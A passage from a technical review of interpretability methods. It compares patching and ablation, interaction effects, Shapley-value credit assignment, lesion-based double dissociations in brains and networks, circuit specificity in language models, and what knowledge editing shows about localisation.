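The same happens with component 2. Patching either component alone changes the answer, but removing either one alone does not. A researcher would therefore judge both components decisive if they used only patching, but dispensable if they used only ablation.

The interventions can disagree even without redundancy, which Khemais gives as the cause. If a constant of −½ replaces component 2, the three totals stay the same with only one component left. The interventions disagree because removing a component takes away its evidence for B, while patching also adds evidence for A. In this example, patching moves the total three times as far as removal does.

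Khemais's experiment on a small trained transformer fits this reading. The network had to look up a value from a list, and a marker indicated whether it had to decode the key first. A search by patching found that only the first MLP layer was enough to change the answer. Patching that layer changed the answer 85% of the time, but ablating that layer's weights still left 57% of answers correct.

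## Interaction: dividing credit among components that work together

Adding up the scores of components tested one at a time gives the effect of the whole group only when no component's effect depends on the others. In each example network, removing both hidden units lowers the output by 1, but the single-removal scores add up to 0 in the either-unit network and 2 in the both-units network.

The gap comes from interaction, the extent to which one component's effect depends on the state of others. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups behave like the either-unit network, since removing them all together does nearly twice as much damage as we would predict from removing each one alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found almost no gap for a random set of heads of the same size, so removing many heads at once isn't enough to produce it.

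### Lesioning many units at once

In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, proposed lesioning random groups of units and working out each unit's contribution from all the results together. Each unit i gets a contribution cᵢ, and the contributions add up to 1 in absolute value. The predicted performance of a damaged network is

performance = f(sum of cᵢ over the intact units)

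where f is a curve that never falls as the sum rises. The method fits f and the contributions together.

The new method was first tested on a ten-unit network built by hand to include redundancy and feedback. Lesioning one unit at a time missed the importance of three redundant units. Correlating activity with performance gave a high score to a unit that had no effect. The method used 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions and identified every unit that mattered. On 230 test combinations, its predictions correlated at 0.9978 with the network's actual performance.

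They also analysed networks that had evolved in simulation to steer agents searching for food. They used the units' contributions to calculate how localised each task was, on a scale from 0 if all units contribute equally, as in Lashley's equipotentiality, to 1 if a single unit does everything. Three of the evolved networks scored 0.35, 0.47 and 0.56.

In the example networks, contributions of ½ each fit every lesion result perfectly. The networks differ in f, with f(½) equal to 1 in the either-unit network and 0 in the both-units network. But contributions of 0.9 and 0.1 fit just as well with a suitable f, even though the two units are interchangeable, so predicting the effects of damage well isn't enough to determine how to divide the credit.

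Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that even simple neuronal systems require multi-lesion analysis. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) used a rule from game theory to divide credit among components.

### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how a team should share its winnings when the members are worth more or less depending on who else is playing. Applied to a network, Shapley's answer is to start with every component removed and restore them one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, averaged over all possible orders:

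φᵢ = average of [V(S and i) − V(S)]

Here S is the set of components restored before i, and V is the network's performance when only the components in brackets are working. The example networks have just two orders:

| Credit for h1 | h1 restored first | h2 restored first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-unit | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both-units | 0 | 1 | ½ |

By symmetry h2 also gets ½, so the values add up to the total effect of 1 in both networks. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that always meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total, a component that never makes a difference gets zero, interchangeable components get equal credit, and a component's score on the sum of two performance measures equals the sum of its scores on each.

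These are good properties for dividing credit, but the Shapley values no longer distinguish the two networks, because every unit gets ½ in both. Disabling the output requires removing both units in the either-unit network but only one in the both-units network. Integrated gradients had the same problem.

Dividing credit is even harder in the backup network from the previous section. Removing its main unit m, its backup r or both gives the same outputs as removing h1, h2 or both in the either-unit network. The Shapley value therefore gives r half the credit, even though r was inactive. No score based only on the outputs after each combination of removals can do better, because those outputs are the same for both networks.

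Keinan and colleagues' method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, also measures interactions between elements. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applied it to spatial attention in cats, using data from lesions and temporary deactivation of brain areas. This is a difficult case because a second lesion can sometimes restore an ability that the first one eliminated.

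Testing every subset of components can take too much computation. Ten components have 1,024 possible subsets, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, early versions of the method required measuring or approximating the network's performance under every combination of lesions.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a group of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image. They removed filters in random orders, replacing each one's output with its mean. They abandoned an order once the network performed too badly for further removals to matter, and stopped measuring a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each of these shortcuts made the calculation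 about ten times faster.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. For four types of image, including zebras and carousels, Ghorbani and Zou also found that removing a group of filters did more damage when they chose the filters by Shapley value than when they chose them by the effect of removing each one alone. In a network that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

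The right way to test a filter's Shapley value is to remove many filters together, because the value averages the filter's effect over networks missing anywhere from none to all of the other filters. Many of those networks hardly work, so a high value doesn't mean that removing the filter from the intact network would do much harm. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) goes further and ablates 75% of the attention heads at a time, to reduce the influence of interactions between heads. Fewer heads were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour when the rankings came from ablating more than half of the heads at a time than when they came from ablating a smaller share.

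### Interaction inside a patching score

Patching a single component also involves interaction, because the rest of the network is still running. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that this interaction is exactly the difference between a component's noising and denoising scores:

noising = denoising + interaction

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

Here x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted input, and Y(x, M(x′)) is the output on x when component M is set to the value it takes on x′. For h1 in the either-unit network, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and adding it to the denoising score of 1 gives the noising score of 0. In the both-units network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and adding it to the denoising score of 0 gives the noising score of 1.

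Every component of a transformer can interact in this way because the residual stream carries other information past it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this information the component's bypass. An attention head's bypass includes the stream's earlier contents and the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Patching the head changes what it adds to the stream but not the bypass, and later layers process the sum of the two.

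Avin, Shpitser and Pearl described the underlying problem in 2005 using the idea of a *recanting witness*, a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and around it. Isolating the effect through the mediator would require this variable to have one value for the mediator and another for everything else, like a witness who changes their story, and standard experiments can't arrange that. The residual stream just before a head is a recanting witness because it feeds both the head and the bypass. A researcher can give the two different values by patching, but must still decide whether the bypass should carry clean or corrupted information. Noising keeps the bypass clean and denoising keeps it corrupted, so when their scores differ, neither score is the only valid measure of the head's effect.

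The size of the interaction depends on how far the component and its bypass move between the two inputs, and on how curved the later layers are:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature)

The δ terms are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Suppose the output is the square of the stream, so the second derivative is always 2. If the component goes from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 3, the interaction is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The four outputs give the same value, 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. If a corrupted input closer to the clean one halves both changes, the interaction falls to a quarter, or 1.5.

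This explains why the rankings from noising and denoising nearly match for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.996) but not for the Mary-and-John task with unrelated names (0.509, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium). On the year-completion task in the still larger GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10. It also explains why Vig and colleagues saw little difference between the two scores for attention heads, since they changed only "she" to "he".

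Interaction vanishes if the component or its bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output add up. The effects often do add up in transformers compiled from a known program. Of 129 such models in one collection, 99 had essentially no interaction for any component. Researchers often test circuit discovery methods on models like these, and a method can pass those tests without having to deal with interaction.

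The interaction in GPT-2 small is large and differs by type of head. These are averages over 1,000 pairs of sentences like the Mary-and-John one:

| Head | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (layer 9, head 9) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Backup name mover (layer 10, head 10) | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| S-inhibition (layer 8, head 10) | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| Induction (layer 5, head 5) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
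| Negative name mover (layer 10, head 7) | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Interaction cancels almost 90% of the name mover's denoising score. Nearly all of the induction head's noising score comes from interaction, because detecting a repeated name doesn't help in the corrupted sentence.

### Interaction among components removed together

When researchers remove several components together, the components can also interact with each other. For two components,

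effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + joint interaction

In the either-unit network this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and in the both-units network it is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. The signs are the opposite of those for a single unit's interaction with the rest of the network:

| | h1 with the rest of the network | h1 and h2 removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Either-unit | −1 | 1 |
| Both-units | 1 | −1 |

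The signs differ because the two measures start from different states. A unit's interaction with the rest is measured from the corrupted state, where, in the either-unit network, restoring a second unit adds nothing once the first is restored. Joint interaction is measured from the clean state, where removing one unit makes the other essential. With only two units, each measure is always the negative of the other. In a larger network they can vary independently, because the "rest of the network" contains much more than the other removed component.

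The backup heads show why it's important to measure both, since measuring one head at a time would have picked out the wrong ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for three of them, including the one in the table above, the joint interaction with the three name movers was at most 0.02 in size, so these heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are there. Yet they interact negatively with the rest of the network, which on its own would suggest that they duplicate the name movers' work. Another backup, head 2 in layer 10, has an interaction of only −0.07 with the rest of the network, but its noising score rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone.

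The S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John". When paired with the heads that detect the repetition, they behave like the both-units network. All 36 such pairs have a negative joint interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the other heads' output. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover head have a positive joint interaction. The negative name movers' own scores are negative, so this positive interaction does not come from redundancy. Without one of the S-inhibition heads (head 6 in layer 8), the negative name movers do about half as much harm.

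On the year-completion task, removing the layer 1 MLP lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Earlier researchers had described the early MLPs mostly as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, but they hadn't removed them in combination. In a pure chain, removing both would have lowered the logit difference by less than the sum, so these two layers seem to do partly overlapping work.

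The joint interaction between two groups of components can also be larger than the effect of removing one of them alone. This is why removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less (3.68) than removing only the 26 in the Mary-and-John circuit (4.75). Removing the other 118 alone lowers it by 1.44, but their joint interaction with the circuit is −2.52. These 118 heads raise the logit difference in favour of the right name when the circuit is present but lower it when the circuit is removed, so removing them as well restores about 1.1 of the 4.75 lost. Removing all the heads lowered the logit difference less than removing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the result isn't due to a few odd sentences.

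The sign of a joint interaction is easy to misread. The both-units network is a gate that requires both units at once, and the combined effect of removing them is half the sum of the single effects. In the either-unit network, where the units are redundant, the combined effect exceeds the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the effects of removing learned features from a model of cell biology, in pairs and in threes. The combined effect averaged 0.74 of the sum of the single effects for pairs and 0.59 for threes from the same biological pathway. Across 5,000 measurements with three features removed, the combined effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1% of cases and larger in 0.14%. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates requiring several of them at once. But the both-units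 network also has a combined effect smaller than the sum, so these measurements don't rule out such gates and are poor evidence of redundancy.

### Remove it, report it or average it?

One response is to look for a way to measure each component without interaction effects. Denoising has no interaction term, but it misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Using very similar inputs shrinks the interaction but also hides some of these heads. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, only a full search over combinations of components is sure to control for interaction, and that is infeasible for current models. Even in GPT-2 small, the heads form 487,344 groups of three.

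Searching for the smallest circuit takes a lot of computation for the same reason, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls it an intractable combinatorial problem. Faster searches look for circuits that are minimal in a weaker sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single element breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of elements breaks it. Suppose a circuit contains two components that add 5 and −5 to the output. Removing either one makes the answer wrong, but removing both changes nothing. The circuit may therefore be locally minimal without being subset-minimal, and a program that tests one component at a time will never find the smaller version.

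Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interaction instead of trying to eliminate it, as some epidemiologists recommend. In one medical study they cite, drinking alcohol seemed to cause infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and to prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages would hide both effects.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, also want more than one number. They measure how much a component helps when everything else in the set is missing, and the least and most it helps in any context. From these they calculate three scores:

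unique = least help

redundant = help when alone − least help

synergistic = most help − help when alone

Each unit of the either-unit network scores 0, 1 and 0, and each unit of the both-units network scores 0, 0 and 1, so this profile distinguishes the two networks, which the Shapley value couldn't do. It also works where scores for pairs fail. For example, if an output is on when an odd number of three inputs are on, knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output. Standard pair scores are then zero or a misleading ±¼, while the profile gives each input a synergistic score of ½.

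Aghilar and colleagues ran all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the Mary-and-John circuit. Among pairs of heads, synergy was strongest between an induction head and an S-inhibition head (0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003). Redundancy was strongest between a duplicate token head and an induction head (0.226, with no synergy). These results fit the circuit well, since duplicate token and induction heads both detect the repetition and S-inhibition heads use the result. But the profile depends on the most extreme contexts, so sampling only some of the combinations can miss them and overestimate how much of a component's help is unique. The profile also gives m and r the same scores in the backup network.

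Telling m from r requires holding r at its actual value while removing m, as in Halpern and Pearl's test. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) remove sets of components while keeping some of the later ones at their clean values, so that these can't compensate, and average over many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers as a group had a higher ordinary noising score (0.74) than the main name movers (0.14). With this method, the main name movers scored higher, 1.16 to 0.60. Holding components fixed doesn't help in the either-unit network, because h2 doesn't respond to h1. The method can find that redundancy only by removing both units together.

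To avoid testing every set of heads, the method trains a score for each head. At each step, it removes sets of heads chosen according to the current scores, then adjusts the scores to favour sets whose removal does more damage. The sets start large and shrink over training. The time a training run takes doesn't depend on how many heads the model has. On Llama-3.1-8B, a run took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising of every head. On the two smaller models, exact noising was faster.

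The improvement in the rankings was modest. Across 15 combinations of model and task, they scored how much of the behaviour disappeared when they removed the top-ranked heads, giving more weight to small sets. With one standard setting per model, their method averaged 0.65 and ordinary noising averaged 0.64. After subtracting the damage to other tasks, the averages were 0.48 and 0.47. Choosing the best settings for each task raised the new method's averages to 0.67 and 0.54, but that comparison favours the new method because only it had settings to choose. Training on sets of heads worked better than training on single heads in all three models. Holding every eligible later head fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3 it reduced the damage to other tasks relative to the damage to the target task, but the top-ranked heads were less effective for disabling and reproducing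 the behaviour.

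## Inferring what a component does from what its removal breaks

Removal scores and Shapley values measure how much a behaviour depends on a component, but not what the component does. In 1961, the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing a resistor from a radio can make the radio howl, even though the resistor's function isn't to suppress howling. Similarly, the output depends on unit u, discussed earlier, even though u only supplies a nearly constant value.

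Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they infer what a part of the brain does from the effects of damaging it. They usually compare tasks, because a part needed for only one task looks more specialised than a part needed for all of them.

### From two patients to two modules

Two patients known as CAV and PW had trouble reading after brain damage. Bullinaria gives the share of words that each could read:

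| | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

A pair of opposite impairments like this is a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have often taken one as evidence that the two tasks use separate modules. The argument goes as follows:

1. Brain damage disables some parts of the system and spares others, and the patient's performance reflects the parts that still work, not a new strategy.
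2. PW reads concrete words much better than abstract ones, so abstract words need something that concrete words don't.
3. CAV shows the opposite pattern, so concrete words also need something that abstract words don't.
4. Each kind of word therefore has its own module.

One patient who fails one task but not another isn't enough to show that the damaged part serves only the failed task, because that task may simply be harder. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

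A second patient doesn't always rule this out. Suppose two tasks rely on the same pool of units in different ways:

| Units still working | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% |

The first patient does better on task 2 than on task 1, and the second does the reverse, but the loss of a single resource explains both results. As the resource is lost, performance on task 1 drops early and then declines slowly, while performance on task 2 holds up for longer and then collapses. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact. It can be recognised here because the first patient outscores the second on both tasks. CAV and PW do not show this pattern, since each outscores the other on one kind of word.

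Step 4 is still too strong. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that short-term and long-term memory could share a large array of modules, with only one module specific to each. Patients could still show a double dissociation, but it wouldn't reveal what those two specific modules did. There may also be no modules at all. Damage to different places in the visual cortex impairs different parts of the visual field, even though the cortex is a continuous map without natural divisions.

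Failing to find a double dissociation is weak evidence against modularity, too. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network of 400 units that contains two modules of 100 units, each serving one task. If a researcher removes 20 units at random, the chance of missing a given module is about 0.3%. Random damage will therefore usually harm both tasks, even though the modules exist. Strokes may reveal modules more easily, because they destroy neighbouring tissue and the brain may keep neurons with a common function close together.

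### Small networks dissociate too easily

In 1978, C. C. Wood lesioned a small model of associative memory and found effects that looked like dissociations. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice objected that the lesions had separated only associations rather than independent tasks, and that single units matter far more in such a small network than in a realistic one. He wrote in 1988 that nobody had yet shown a strong double dissociation from two lesions in "a properly distributed network".

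Bullinaria and Chater looked for one in networks with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. The task was to copy a pattern of eight ons and offs, except that when the first four were all on or all off, the last three had to be flipped. This gave 224 patterns that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. These are some of the strongest effects in a typical network:

| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
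|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Shrink all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Bullinaria and Chater think a few units happened to affect the output strongly but "do not perform any identifiable function on their own". Someone who trusted the argument above would instead conclude that the network handled the rule and the exceptions separately.

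They even found dissociations in networks with random weights, which had learned neither task. Of 10,000 cases, 85 were so extreme that, by a standard statistical test, only one should have occurred by chance. The test probably overstated the evidence because it treats errors as independent, but one unit can cause the same error on many similar patterns. A significant difference between two tasks is therefore not enough to show that a unit is specialised.

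### Why size matters

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reported that these double dissociations disappeared in larger networks, leaving only a single dissociation in which regular items survived more damage than exceptions.

Bullinaria traces this to training. Training a reading network on "dint" also improves its pronunciation of "tint", because both words need similar weight changes. Training on "pint" makes its pronunciation of "tint" worse, and training on "comb" hardly affects it. Regular words therefore reinforce one another, which moves the total input to their output units further from the point where the answer would change.

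Suppose an output unit is on when its total input is at least 2.2, and that total is 10 for a regular word and 4 for an exception. Damage that halves every contribution lowers the totals to 5 and 2, so the network gets only the exception wrong. It gets the regular word wrong only when less than 22% of that word's original total remains.

This explanation works only if each unit's contribution is small, so that damage lowers the total gradually. To check this, Bullinaria divides each contribution (activation times outgoing weight) by the total:

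C = cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢⱼ is the contribution of hidden unit j to output i. The ratio can exceed 1 when contributions cancel. If three units contribute 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2 and the first unit's ratio is 2.5. Removing that unit changes the total to −3 and reverses the answer. If every ratio is far below 1, many units have to fail before the answer changes.

Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on the same task. Many contributions in the smaller network were much larger than the total, but very few were in the larger one. Bullinaria concludes that avoiding small-scale effects can take "tens, or even hundreds, of times the minimal number" of hidden units. Bullinaria and Chater's 16-unit network had only about twice the minimum.

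For a psychologist, a unit with a large ratio is an artefact, because the network is only a model of a brain with many more neurons. The unit's importance is real to someone studying the network itself, but its function may still have little to do with the difference between the two tasks.

Even in a large network, a double dissociation does not necessarily reveal modules. In 1993, Virginia Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and found that damage impaired its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. Bullinaria attributes this result to frequency rather than regularity, because the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often in training.

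Bullinaria then trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, light damage harmed mostly the regular items and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. Removing units and removing connections produced this shift at different rates, so the right amount of each gave a full double dissociation in networks with no modules. This qualifies the 1995 conclusion, which came from networks without such a balance of item frequencies. Real languages may have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

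### Plaut's network and the word "module"

Researchers can also wrongly assume that two symptoms need two causes. People with deep dyslexia make semantic errors, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and usually also visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes one view that these patients had several independent deficits that occurred together for anatomical reasons.

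Hinton and Shallice (1991) found a simpler explanation by damaging a network that had learned to turn letters into meanings. Its activity settled into a stable pattern, called an attractor, for each word's meaning. They tried setting some weights to zero, adding random numbers to all the weights, and removing some hidden units (as listed in Small, 1991, *Focal and Diffuse Lesions of Cognitive Models*). The damaged network made semantic errors, visual errors and errors that were both, such as "skirt" for "shirt".

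David Plaut (1995) used a later version of this network to produce the double dissociation between abstract and concrete words. The network had learned to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. It represented concrete words with more semantic features than abstract ones, and extra "clean-up" units helped its activity settle on a meaning. Removing connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, which relied more on these direct connections. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words, whose richer meanings made them rely more on those units.

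Plaut presented this as a double dissociation without modules, which seems to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. Bullinaria thinks the two sides agree about how the networks behave and differ only over whether to call the two damaged places modules. Both handle both kinds of word, but to different degrees. The philosopher Jerry Fodor required a module to be innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, whereas the psychologist Max Coltheart required none of these. Bullinaria suggests dropping the term "module" and describing what each network does.

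That resolves most, but not all, of the dispute. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either pathway in Plaut's network could produce either deficit, so the pathways can't simply be modules for the two kinds of word. Each hidden or clean-up layer had only 10 units, so losing a single unit may have mattered enough to cause some of the unusual cases.

Malharin and colleagues tested a simpler network with no hidden units. Letters connected directly to 113 semantic features, which also connected to one another. The researchers trained 10 networks on 80 words, made 10 copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damaging the connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage it harmed concrete words more in some copies. Damaging the connections among the features disproportionately harmed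 only concrete words.

They count the first result as a double dissociation from damage to a single place. Their criterion is generous because it requires only that some copies do worse on one kind of word and some on the other. If the average difference is small, random variation alone will produce both patterns. *Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) examined the same problem by applying 1,000 random lesions to each of two networks and testing their knowledge of living and non-living things. On average, a double dissociation appeared only in the network with modular structure, but the researchers could find one in either network by picking rare lesions. Two striking patients or ablations are therefore much weaker evidence than the whole distribution of results. Chater concludes that double dissociation can't reliably reveal how a mind is organised,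 and that researchers need to judge each case alongside other evidence.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games still ran. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only some of the games.

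Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. In a brain, this pattern would suggest specialisation, but the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and none is dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. One game may need an operation that the others happen not to use, so whether a transistor appears specialised for a game depends on which games the researchers chose to test.

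Jonas and Kording caution against generalising from chips to brains. A neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and a small team designed the chip while evolution produced the brain. Removing larger groups of transistors and testing simpler behaviours than whole games might have revealed more, but a researcher who didn't already understand the chip wouldn't know which groups or behaviours to choose.

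### Circuits that every task needs

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* in effect looks for double dissociations in language models among six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, a version of the Mary-and-John task, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. The researchers studied five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used EAP-IG or RelP to score the components and picked the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components picked for at least half of its examples.

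They then asked two questions. A circuit is consistent if the components picked for each example mostly belong to it. To measure whether it is also specific, they removed circuits and tested accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is only 5. These are the results, with EAP-IG first and RelP second:

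| | Attention heads and MLP layers | Single MLP units |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent, and for most tasks removing one did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types, which is the usual test of whether a circuit matters. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components (14 MLP layers and three heads), and one of the heads attended mainly to the marker at the start of the text. Such components may be needed for many tasks without being specific to any one, like a radio's power supply.

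A small gap might also arise because removing so many shared components broke the whole model, hiding any differences between the circuits. The researchers therefore compared circuits in pairs and removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least about as much as the task whose components were removed. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, so at least one task had components of its own.

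This changes how to interpret overlapping circuits. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 medium used 78% of the same attention heads for the Mary-and-John task and a task about coloured objects, which they took as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. Without a comparison with unrelated tasks, we can't rule out that almost any task needs these heads. The overlap alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, but evidence about what the heads do could be.

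Circuits of single MLP units had the opposite strengths. Removing one of these circuits harmed its own task far more than the others, except on the Mary-and-John task, where accuracy didn't change. But different examples of the same task relied on mostly different units. Features from a sparse autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B gave similar results. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy, compared with 29.7% for MLP units.

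The main contrast also held when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of zeros. Boolean logic is harder to judge than the other tasks because four of the five models got only 57–72% of its true-or-false questions right even when intact. None of the tasks required a long answer or several steps. Larger models might also have more room for separate mechanisms.

### Finding a fact and changing it

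If a component stores a fact, editing that component should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues reasoned this way when they used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to justify editing the middle MLP layers of a language model.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They traced many facts through the model GPT-J, edited those facts at different layers, and compared the results. Tracing didn't show which layer would be best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and at the layer they examined most closely, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit. They also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped to predict success for one of these, but knowing which layer had been edited was a much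 better predictor.

A small network shows how this can happen. Let its output be Y = m + n, where m is 1 on the clean input and n is always 0. Patching shows that m carries all the information and n carries none. But editing n's incoming weights so that n becomes −1 on the clean input sets Y to 0 without changing m. Tracing identifies where information normally flows, whereas an edit only has to cancel its effect somewhere before the output. Hase and colleagues' result therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location, but not that tracing was wrong about where the model recalls facts.

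Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) made this second point more directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They looked for the best possible edits to a few attention heads that supposedly controlled whether a model's answers were truthful. Edits to randomly chosen heads could work as well as retraining the whole model.

Other work suggests that localisation can help with editing if it identifies a mechanism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain so that a model would forget or change a fact. Some methods chose components by their effect on the output. Another chose the MLP layers that look up a subject's attributes, which researchers had identified partly from what the model's intermediate activations represented. Edits to these layers had fewer side effects and held up better when the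 researchers reworded the question or tried to retrain the model on the lost information. An edit that only overrides a fact may change the answer to one question but leave the model able to use the original information when answering others.

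## Which parts to count as components

A researcher has to divide a network into parts before measuring their importance, and the choice of parts affects the result. In both example networks, the output depends only on the sum h1 + h2. If the researcher treats that sum as one component, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0 in each network, and the noising and denoising results agree. The either-unit network looks redundant only if the researcher treats h1 and h2 as separate components.

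### Local and distributed representation

In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing, and each unit belongs to many patterns. The 1986 family-tree network used local representations in its input units and distributed ones in its hidden units.

Removing a unit from a local representation deletes one thing. Removing one from a distributed representation alters many things, and may not remove any of them cleanly. Suppose two features, p and q, are each either 1 or −1, and a network stores them in units a and b:

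a = p + q

b = p − q

The output is Y = (a + b)/2, which equals p, so q has no effect on it. A direction is a fixed combination of unit activities, and removing a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it. When p = 1, the removals give:

| q | a | b | Y, intact | Y without a | Y without b | Y without the direction for p | Y without the direction for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
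| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whether a unit seems to matter depends on q, which the output doesn't use. The direction for p, in which a and b rise together, is at 45° to both units. Removing that direction always removes p, so the direction is a better component here than either unit.

Paul Smolensky worked out in 1986 when such a change of axes matters. If all the units are linear, a description in terms of directions follows rules of the same form as one in terms of units, so neither is more fundamental. A nonlinear function breaks this symmetry because the network applies it to each unit separately. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses this to argue for treating units as components. If two networks' representations of a hard task differ only by a linear map plus a constant, and both networks really use their nonlinearities, then their individual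 units must also match, apart from order and scale. The argument doesn't extend to single entries of the residual stream, which pass through no such function.

Neurons and attention heads are also easier to work with, since they already exist in the model and a researcher can ablate or patch them without training anything. Mueller and colleagues point out that finding other directions requires an extra tool, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

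### Selective units and important units

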